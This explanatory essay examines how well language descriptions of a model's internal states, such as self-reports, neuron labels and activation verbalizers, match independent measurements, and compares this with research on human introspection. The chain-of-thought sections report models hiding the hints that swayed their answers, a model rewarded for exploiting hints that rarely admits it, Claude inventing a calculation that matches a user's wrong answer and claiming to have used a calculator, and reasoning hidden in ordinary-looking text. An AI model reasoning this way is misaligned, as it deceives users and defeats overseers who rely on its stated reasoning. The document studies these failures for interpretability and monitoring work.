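# Checking language descriptions of a model's internal states against independent measurements

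## Internal states, descriptions of them, and what it means for one to track the other

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in words and produces words, but in between it works only with numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes them as long lists of numbers that are about as hard to read as activity in a brain. Several methods now turn these numbers into English sentences, such as "the model suspects that it is being tested" or "this unit responds to legal language". Finding out whether these sentences are true of the numbers is much harder than reading them.

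The network splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers from the layer below and passes one vector per token to the next layer (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 36 layers, computes 7,200 activations for a 200-token text, each thousands of numbers long. An internal state is whatever some of these vectors encode at a given moment, for instance that the user is a doctor. An upstream state is one that a description is about, that existed before the description, and that ought to have helped cause it.

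The easiest way to get a description of a model's state is to ask the model, and its answer is called a self-report. A neuron label is a short phrase that a person or a second model writes after looking at the inputs that most activate one neuron. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces this procedure back to work on GPT-2. A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and writes a description of it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains verbalizers to answer free-form questions about activations, which are added to the verbalizer's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), combines a verbalizer with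 a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. The two are trained together until the description is enough to rebuild the original activation.

### Plausible and faithful

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe asking Google's Gemini in late 2024 for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written the poem. The account had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The account would be a good description of how a person writes a poem, and Comșa and Shanahan think it most likely imitates the many such descriptions in the training data.

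The standard vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which applies it to explanations of a model's decisions. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) extends the distinction to reports of states, such as "I'm uncertain". A description of a state is likewise faithful when it is true of that state.

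Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. Raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so they can only rate how good it looks. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlighted text played no part in any answer.

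Fluency is worth even less as evidence, since producing fluent text is what language models do whatever they receive. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, extracted features from them and ran the usual automatic labelling. In many settings the labels scored about as well as labels for a trained network. (A random network still passes on something about its input, so the labels may be true of the texts that excite a feature. They cannot be true of a learned computation, because there is none.)

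A confident tone doesn't show that a description is correct. The four activation oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested named a hidden word correctly in 17% to 65% of samples, and the answer alone didn't indicate whether it was right. In one pair of samples from a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave one right answer and one wrong answer, and rated its confidence at 100% for both.

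Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy of a model writes nonsense when given an activation in the slot where a word should go. After training, it writes fluently even when it is wrong. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a trained NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. Such a fluent false claim is called a confabulation.

### Agreement and change

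If how a description reads tells us so little, we can only check it by comparing it with the state. Let S be the state, D the description and X the visible text. In the simple case where D names one of S's possible values, D tracks S when it meets two conditions.

Agreement: P(S = s | D = s, X = x) > P(S = s | X = x)

Change: P(D | do(S = s), X = x) ≠ P(D | do(S = s′), X = x)

The agreement condition requires D to carry information about S beyond what the text gives. Someone who has read the text should become more confident that the state is s when they learn that the description names s. In the change condition, "do" means that an experimenter sets the state directly inside the network and leaves the text unchanged. The condition requires the description to change when the state is set to a different value.

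X appears in both lines because much of what anyone might say about a state can be guessed from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that is accessible from inside a model but not by prompting it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) expresses the same idea in terms of what can be determined from a monitor's input. The conversation alone is enough to determine that "the user asks about trademark compliance", so a monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations gains no advantage on that claim. It can only do better on claims that the transcript leaves open, which include most of what an overseer wants to know, such as what the model plans.

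With fixed weights, the activations that a text produces are a function of the text. A reader who could work through the whole network by hand could therefore compute S from X, and no description could add anything. So the agreement condition makes sense only relative to someone who has the text but not the network, or across several networks that read the same text. The hidden-word test takes the second approach by giving the same prompts to twenty copies of one model, each trained to keep a different word secret, so that only the secret varies. The change condition avoids the problem because, after an intervention, the text alone no longer determines the state.

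A description that tracks a state must change when the state changes, not just agree with it, because a true description may not depend on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its training taught it the phrase. He requires, among other things, that an introspective report be grounded, meaning that the report would have been different if the state had been different. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, likewise reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

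Agreement between a description and a state also means little if the description would fit any state. Denamganaï notes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, and such a claim scores zero on his measure of informativeness. It also fails both conditions here, because it doesn't raise any probability and no intervention can change it.

### A guesser and a reader

An ordinary accuracy score can be the same for someone who has access to a state and someone who is guessing. Suppose a yes/no state is "yes" for 80 of 100 texts, and nothing in the wording of a text reveals which value it has. A guesser who always answers "yes" is right in 80 cases. A reader who has real access to the state, and is right 80% of the time whichever value it has, gets 64 of the 80 "yes" cases and 16 of the 20 "no" cases, which is also 80.

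If we flip the state in every case and leave the texts unchanged, 20 cases are "yes" and 80 are "no". The guesser still answers "yes" every time, so its score falls to 20 correct. The reader gets 16 of the 20 "yes" cases and 64 of the 80 "no" cases right, so its score stays at 80.

In this example, a closer look at the unflipped cases would have exposed the guesser. When the reader answers "yes", the state is "yes" in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%, and when it answers "no", the state is "yes" in 50%. The guesser's answer leaves the probability at the initial 80%. But if the wording carries hints about the state, a describer that uses only the wording could be right in 90 cases and beat the reader on the natural texts. Its answers would stay the same after the flip, so it would then be right in only 10.

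The reader's score stays steady after the flip only because the reader is equally accurate on both values. A reader that correctly identified 95% of the "yes" cases and 20% of the "no" cases would also score 80% at the start, and would drop to 35% after the flip. Such a reader has some access to the state, but much less than its first score suggests.

### Measuring the state some other way

Both conditions assume that somebody knows what S is without consulting D. An independent measurement is a reading of the state that uses neither the description nor the system that produced it. Šekrst and Geld distinguish methods by whether the check on an explanation stays independent of the explanation. This requirement rules out relying only on a reconstructor trained together with the verbalizer, because its success may rest on habits the two share. For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*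 (2026) scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the co-trained one.

The most common instrument is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to read one property from a model's activations. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) built probes for four affective states, including sad versus happy, in eight models. For each state, they had the model answer neutral questions under two opposite instructions, averaged the activations for each instruction, and took the difference between the averages, rescaled by the variance, as a direction v. The probe's score for an activation h is the dot product h · v. For the sad versus happy probe, the score is high when h points in the "happy" direction.

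A probe can detect something that is only correlated with the property, so it must be checked without using the description under test. Martorell and Bianchi ran two such checks. In the first, they pushed the model along v and asked an outside model which of two responses sounded happier. In the second, they had the model write as happily as possible, deleted that instruction, and confirmed that the probe's score rose. Their probes mostly passed. They concede that the probes may detect the emotion a text expresses, which is a weaker result than detecting a state independent of the conversation.

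This pushing is called steering. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. Lindsey made such a vector by recording a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control text. Steering puts a known content into the network while the visible text stays the same, as the change condition requires. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this design. It keeps the candidate text constant, varies the presence and position of the injection, and tests whether the model's report changes accordingly.

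Patching replaces where steering adds. The experimenter takes an activation, or a part of one, from a run on one text and inserts it into a run on another. Šekrst and Geld's standard example is a close relative. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin", and an analysis suggested that it represents "Texas" on the way. When the experimenters suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Had the analysis been wrong, the swap would probably have done something else. (The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, so the check is not perfectly clean.)

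Attribution patching estimates how much each component of a network contributes to an output. Atkinson and colleagues applied it to models that had learned to make choices for fictitious characters. The components that mattered for choosing and those that mattered for reporting overlapped more in models whose reports matched their choices (average similarity 0.34) than in models whose reports did not (0.08).

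A model's rating of its own state can change when that state is steered and still agree poorly with the state before the question, which is the one people want to know about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their own states from 0 to 9. Steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings do respond to the models' internal states. Yet even where rating and probe were positively and significantly associated, the probe's score explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the rating when read before the question, and 13.6% when read after it. The question itself had shifted the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

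Self-reports can also stay nearly the same when the internal state changes. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compares reports made with an injected emotion present against reports made from the text alone. In the one setting where a model named the emotion at all, it did so in 4 of 120 trials, and the text-only report named it in 3 of the same 120. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* documents the opposite failure, in which self-reports change with the framing while the functional state stays the same.

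### What the requirement would require

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that nobody should trust a self-report as a measure of a state unless someone has shown that it tracks the state the model was in before it was asked. But "trust" is ambiguous here.

On the strictest reading, tracking is needed to trust a single claim, so nobody should believe that a model suspects a test at a particular token until someone has measured that suspicion. The description would then be of little use, since whoever could check it would already have the answer. On a looser reading, tracking is needed to trust a method for a class of claims. If a verbalizer is accurate about states that researchers can measure, that is a reason to trust its claims of the same kind about states they have not measured. This reasoning depends on what counts as the same kind. For beliefs, the measured and unmeasured cases may differ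 widely because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say of a model's belief that it is under evaluation, there is no ground truth to compare with. The remaining possibility is that neither kind of trust needs tracking, and that other evidence, such as how well a description predicts behaviour, can justify some trust by itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs or a single input. Tracking also comes in degrees, as with the reader that dropped from 80 to 35, so for each version of the question we also have to specify how much tracking is enough, and for what use.

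## Explanations that people and language models give of their own behaviour

People fluently explain why they took a job or why they like someone. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such explanations often do not come from observing the process they describe. Instead, people report whichever cause seems plausible given their theories about what usually causes what. Nisbett and Wilson could argue this because they could find out what had influenced people without asking them.

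### Causes that people name

In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

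The independent measurement here is the count of choices at each position. It shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced, since some people would have picked the right-most pair anyway. Šekrst and Geld note that Smith and Miller raised this objection in 1978. Even so, many of the denials must have been false, because the effect was large and almost everyone denied it.

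People are also inaccurate when they admit an influence. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to make "Tide" a more common answer. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When asked whether the pairs had affected them, about a third said that they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students each pair had really influenced by subtracting the target answers of students who hadn't learned the pair from those of students who had. They then divided the number of students who claimed an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%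 across the eight words, which means that for some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more students claimed one than could have had it.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The students whose version lacked the passage then read it and predicted how it would have affected them. Their predictions were very close to the mistaken reports of the students who had read it as part of the scene.

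This last comparison is the most useful one for our question because it shows that someone who had never been in the state could produce the reports just as well. In the terms of the agreement condition, the reports added nothing to what an outsider could guess from the situation. Nisbett and Wilson accept that reports are sometimes correct, when the real cause is noticeable and also looks like a plausible cause. But on their account, people arrive at correct reports by the same guesswork as wrong ones.

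Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their failure rates tell us little about everyday life. (They add that they were bad at this. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the reports.)

### A choice that the experimenters recorded

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to check individual reports. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter slid the photograph over to the participant and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had just rejected.

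Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed. Participants noticed somewhat more often when they had more time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

People who missed the switch then explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them as emotional, detailed and confident as ordinary ones. Some explanations named a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked the blonde woman. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the participant was holding the picture of the solemn woman.

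The independent measurement was the pointing gesture, which the experimenter saw before the participant gave any explanation. The design reverses the change condition, because the state (the choice) stayed the same while the visible evidence changed. A good description should also have stayed the same, but many changed.

The experiment recorded which face participants chose, but not why they chose it. Johansson and colleagues treat the remark about the smile as an unquestionable case of truthful report. The remark does show that the participant still had something of the original face in mind, but the experiment didn't measure whether the smile had attracted them. The explanations also weren't entirely invented. Šekrst and Geld describe a later version by Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) that used a brain-computer interface. People's reports drew on both their own evidence about the decision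 and the feedback they received, and false feedback had more influence when their own evidence was weak.

### What people are attending to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that psychologists had been asking the wrong questions. In their model, whatever a person is attending to is held in short-term memory, and the person can put it into words. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle is doing this. If an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, the person has no memory of it and has to infer an answer.

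They find that most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review encouraged people to infer their answers rather than remember them. Some questions gave so much background that people could answer without remembering anything. Others were about things that could not have been in memory. For example, people who accepted more electric shocks than another group could not remember why they differed from that group, because they never made that comparison. Questions were also often asked too late for people to remember what they had been thinking.

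Both sides cite an experiment by Maier as evidence. His subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once, and the solution was to make one of them swing. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson stress that when Maier gave a useless hint first, the subjects who saw it credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the real hint. Those who didn't report it had experienced the solution as arriving all at once, so on Ericsson and Simon's model they had no intermediate step to report.

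Ericsson and Simon describe a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people gave reports while they worked. On each trial, people stated a rule and then placed a card, and the placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The placement is the independent measurement, but it is a weaker check than it appears, since people may follow a rule because they have just stated it. The report would then be a cause of the behaviour, and we would still not know whether it described a state that already existed.

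The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. The two sides still disagree about whether people can observe the process that leads from one result to the next. Šekrst and Geld point out that a person may accurately describe what they considered and still be mistaken about why they reached their conclusion.

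### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model can answer a question about something it has already done, much as people did in the interviews about stockings. It can also write out its reasoning before giving an answer, which is called a chain of thought.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

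To see what the model had done, Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps leading from one particular prompt to one particular output. Single neurons in a language model tend to take part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers first trained a replacement for them with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers ran this replacement with the original model's attention patterns (which govern how information moves between tokens) and added correction terms wherever it didn't match the original. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the graph with features as nodes and contributions as the lines between them. Finally, they deleted the parts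 that hardly mattered and grouped similar features by hand.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths that run in parallel:

- The approximate path starts with features for adding something near 57. These feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds one for a sum near 92.
- The exact path deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for a sum ending in 5.

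The paths combine at the output. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues also computed the graph for the longer conversation that contained the question about method, and found that the same features contributed to the answer 95.

The model's explanation is partly right. Its first step, 6 + 9, has a counterpart in the exact path, which works rather like a memorised table of one-digit sums. But the graph contains no step that carries the 1 or adds the tens column. The model instead gets the size of the answer from a rough estimate of the whole sum.

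This independent measurement doesn't use the model's explanation, but it describes a substitute for the model, so on its own it is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested one part of it on a different task. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it has to work out the year 1995 from the volume number and the year the journal began. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit. This is good evidence for the exact path, but the evidence that the model doesn't carry a digit is weaker, because an attribution graph is incomplete and may miss a mechanism.

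Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the two abilities arise. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to do sums by whatever route training happened to produce. Nisbett and Wilson's account fits this well. Carrying the 1 is the explanation that anybody who went to school would guess, and someone who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would give the same one. (One could say in the model's defence that "how did you get that?" may be a request for a justification, and carrying is a perfectly good justification of 95. It fails only as an account of what happened.)

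Ericsson and Simon's point also applies, because the model had answered in one word, so the text contained no intermediate step for the explanation to draw on. Attention can pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the relevant states may still have been accessible, but nothing in the explanation suggests that the model used them.

### From Dallas to Austin

The capital-city example from the previous section came from the same work. Claude had to complete a sentence, and the attribution graph suggests that it reached "Austin" in two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. (There is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two steps are not the whole story.)

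Here the researchers proposed the explanation and could test its predictions. If it is right, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but not the features that prepare the model to name a capital, and this is what happened. Suppressing those capital-naming features should make the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital, which it did. As a further test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the answer changed to "Sacramento" as predicted.

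The independent measurement is the word that the original model produces after the change. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features before measuring their effects, so the results could have contradicted the labels. The explanation that the model added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1 could be tested in the same way. If the model carried a 1, some internal state should represent it, and removing that state should change the answer from 95 to 85. The graph showed no such state.

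Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are the successes. The way the intervention works guarantees some of the effects on other features, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. Nobody asked Claude how it had arrived at "Austin". It might well have said, correctly, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But anyone could have guessed that explanation, so it would not have shown that Claude had access to its internal state representing Texas, just as its wrong explanation of the addition did not show access to how it had added.

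### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to produce. An easier way to test a chain of thought uses the same logic as the stockings study. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the answer changes, the hint made the difference. This comparison is the independent measurement, and researchers can then check whether the chain of thought includes the hint among the reasons for the answer.

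Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased their prompts, for instance by arranging the answers to the example questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

Two years later, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They inserted six types of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA, two collections of exam-style problems. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with rewards for exploiting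 hints, it exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on twelve open-weight reasoning models. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern, and information that the model ought not to use. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

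How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They least often acknowledged what Young calls consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that exploit a tendency to agree with the user (53.9%). He had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in grading code. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

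No single figure, including the low ones from 2025, holds for reasoning models in general. The rise from 39% to 89.9% does not measure progress at DeepSeek, because the figures come from different studies and the scoring is unstable. In related work, Young had three automatic methods classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that play on agreement with the user, two of the methods agreed hardly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). We can tell quite well when a hint changed an answer, but it is harder to measure whether the text contains an admission of this.

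A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress mention of it to the user. That may be so, but a keyword has more chances to appear in a long stretch of reasoning, and a final answer doesn't normally list everything that went into it.

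The guesser from the previous section illustrates a more basic weakness in the score, which counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint it saw would score 100%, even though its reports would not depend on whether the hint had any effect. To tell such a model from one that has access to the influence, we would also need to know how often a model claims an influence that wasn't there, as many of the students did with their word pairs.

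Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude's internal computation during this kind of failure. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate unaided, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand, and Claude's chain of thought presented a calculation that arrived at 4. According to the attribution graph, the model had divided the user's 4 by the 5 it would later multiply by, then written the result, 0.8, as if it were the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. Changing the user's number changed the result of the reasoning. For comparison, the researchers gave the model a problem with the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate. The graph showed that the model actually computed the square root of 64, and it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

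The hint test also works on other kinds of description, and researchers have applied it to verbalizers. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs fully share the problem, because their training also rewards text for something other than describing the process accurately.

### When a model needs the written steps

The hint experiments may make stated reasoning look worse than it is. A hint gives the answer away, so the model does not need written steps to reach it, and the steps it writes can be about something else. Many other tasks do require written steps. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can carry out before producing the next token. If a calculation needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. The text is then part of the computation, like the working in a long multiplication done on paper, and the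 answer depends on it.

This reply echoes Ericsson and Simon, who trusted people's reports of the information they were using at the moment but distrusted explanations they constructed afterwards. Young attributes to Baker and colleagues the related position that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring a model without perfectly mirroring its internal computation, provided that it correlates with the behaviour the monitor cares about.

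However, the reply applies only to tasks that are too hard without written steps but manageable with them. Difficulty alone does not make the text trustworthy. Claude could not compute the cosine without written steps, and the calculation it wrote was false. In a third version of the experiment, with no suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of real computation.

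Researchers can check a model's written steps independently by testing whether its answer depends on them. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, then looked at whether the answers changed. If the answer stays the same without the steps, the model did not need them. Young reports that this dependence varied substantially from task to task, so researchers need to measure it for each kind of task.

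A chain of thought may leave out something that shaped the answer, even when the answer depends on the chain. For example, a model could need every line of a long calculation but have chosen its starting assumption because of a hint it never mentions. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that a record of someone's thinking is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. With language models, what the record contains can also mislead. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text, so that the answer depends on the words but not on what a human reader takes them to mean.

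## Written labels for neurons and learned features

A neuron in a language model produces one number for each token, and researchers can record that number for any text. They can therefore check a written label for the neuron, such as "days of the week", by using it to predict the numbers and comparing the predictions with the recorded values. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and scored them this way.

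### Explain, simulate and compare

The method uses GPT-4 in two separate roles. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university course:

1. Researchers run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. They show GPT-4 the texts on which the neuron was most active, together with the activations, and ask for a short label.
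3. They give the label and some texts, but no activations, to a second copy of GPT-4. This copy, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
4. They compute the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations.

If a is the recorded activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and a bar marks the average over all tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

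It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the recorded values, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

The recorded activations are an independent measurement because recording them requires neither the label nor GPT-4. But a label describes how a neuron behaves across all texts, not its state at one moment, so steering the neuron on a single text would not change the label. The closest equivalent of the change condition is to swap labels between neurons. If a label is specific to its own neuron, another neuron's label should predict that neuron's activity much worse.

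Most of the labels scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. OpenAI's post reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but says most of these neurons are not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did.

### Labels that cover too much and too little

A label with a high score can still leave a lot out. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the best labels available. They first tested whether each neuron is active on everything its label names and on nothing else.

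To test neuron labels, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fit the label. On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a label activated its neuron (the precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fit its label (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when they paired labels with random neurons, so the labels carry information about their neurons.

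The test counted any activation above zero as active. This makes high precision easier to reach, because even a weak response to a phrase the label covers counts as a success. It makes high recall harder, because the label also has to cover phrases that barely activate the neuron. The low recall may therefore make the labels look worse than they are, but the threshold can't explain the low precision.

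The original score missed these errors because of the texts it used. According to Huang and colleagues, it used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score unless one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 1 text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

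### A neuron for small changes

One neuron label that Huang and colleagues studied was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote sentences that fit it, such as one about a pandemic with a negligible impact on the economy, and then replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that the impact became drastic. If the label were right, the neuron should not have activated on the altered sentences, but its activations on them had a similar distribution to those on the originals.

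A made-up example shows how such a label can score well. Suppose each text has a single activation, either 0 or 1. The five top texts all describe small changes, and the neuron is active on each. The five random texts mention no change, and the neuron is inactive. A simulator that follows the label gets all ten right, for a correlation of 1. If we add five texts about drastic or momentous changes, the neuron is active on all of them, but the simulator predicts 0. The correlation falls to 0.5, even though the label and the neuron are the same as before.

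The neuron may respond to how large or important a change is said to be, regardless of its direction. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels by hand and found at least 6 such cases involving opposites. Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and its failures involved days without "on" before them. In most of the errors, though, the neuron was active on a coherent concept unrelated to its label, and no short label can cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts.

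Vague wording also makes labels harder to test, because it is less clear what would count as evidence against them. More than 30% of the labels from 2023 contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

### What happens when the neuron changes

Even a label that correctly predicts when a neuron is active may not describe what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Both functions fit the same activations, and researchers could distinguish them only by changing the neuron.

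Huang and colleagues tested this with patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron labeled "years" carries the year through the computation, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They built two such tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, locations and verbs. Because patching a single neuron rarely changes an answer, they patched groups, starting with the neurons whose labels fitted the concept with the highest scores.

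On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than neurons that Huang and colleagues chose directly by activation on the test words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the effect, so choosing by label mostly missed neurons that were influential.

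Bills and colleagues arguably meant their labels to describe only when a neuron is active. They also devised a causal test, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because the causal test took a lot of compute, and they found correlation a reasonable proxy. But anyone who reads the label "years" and concludes that the model is using a year at that point is relying on a stronger claim, that the neuron affects the output in the way its label suggests. Huang and colleagues found little or no evidence for that claim.

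### Features in place of neurons

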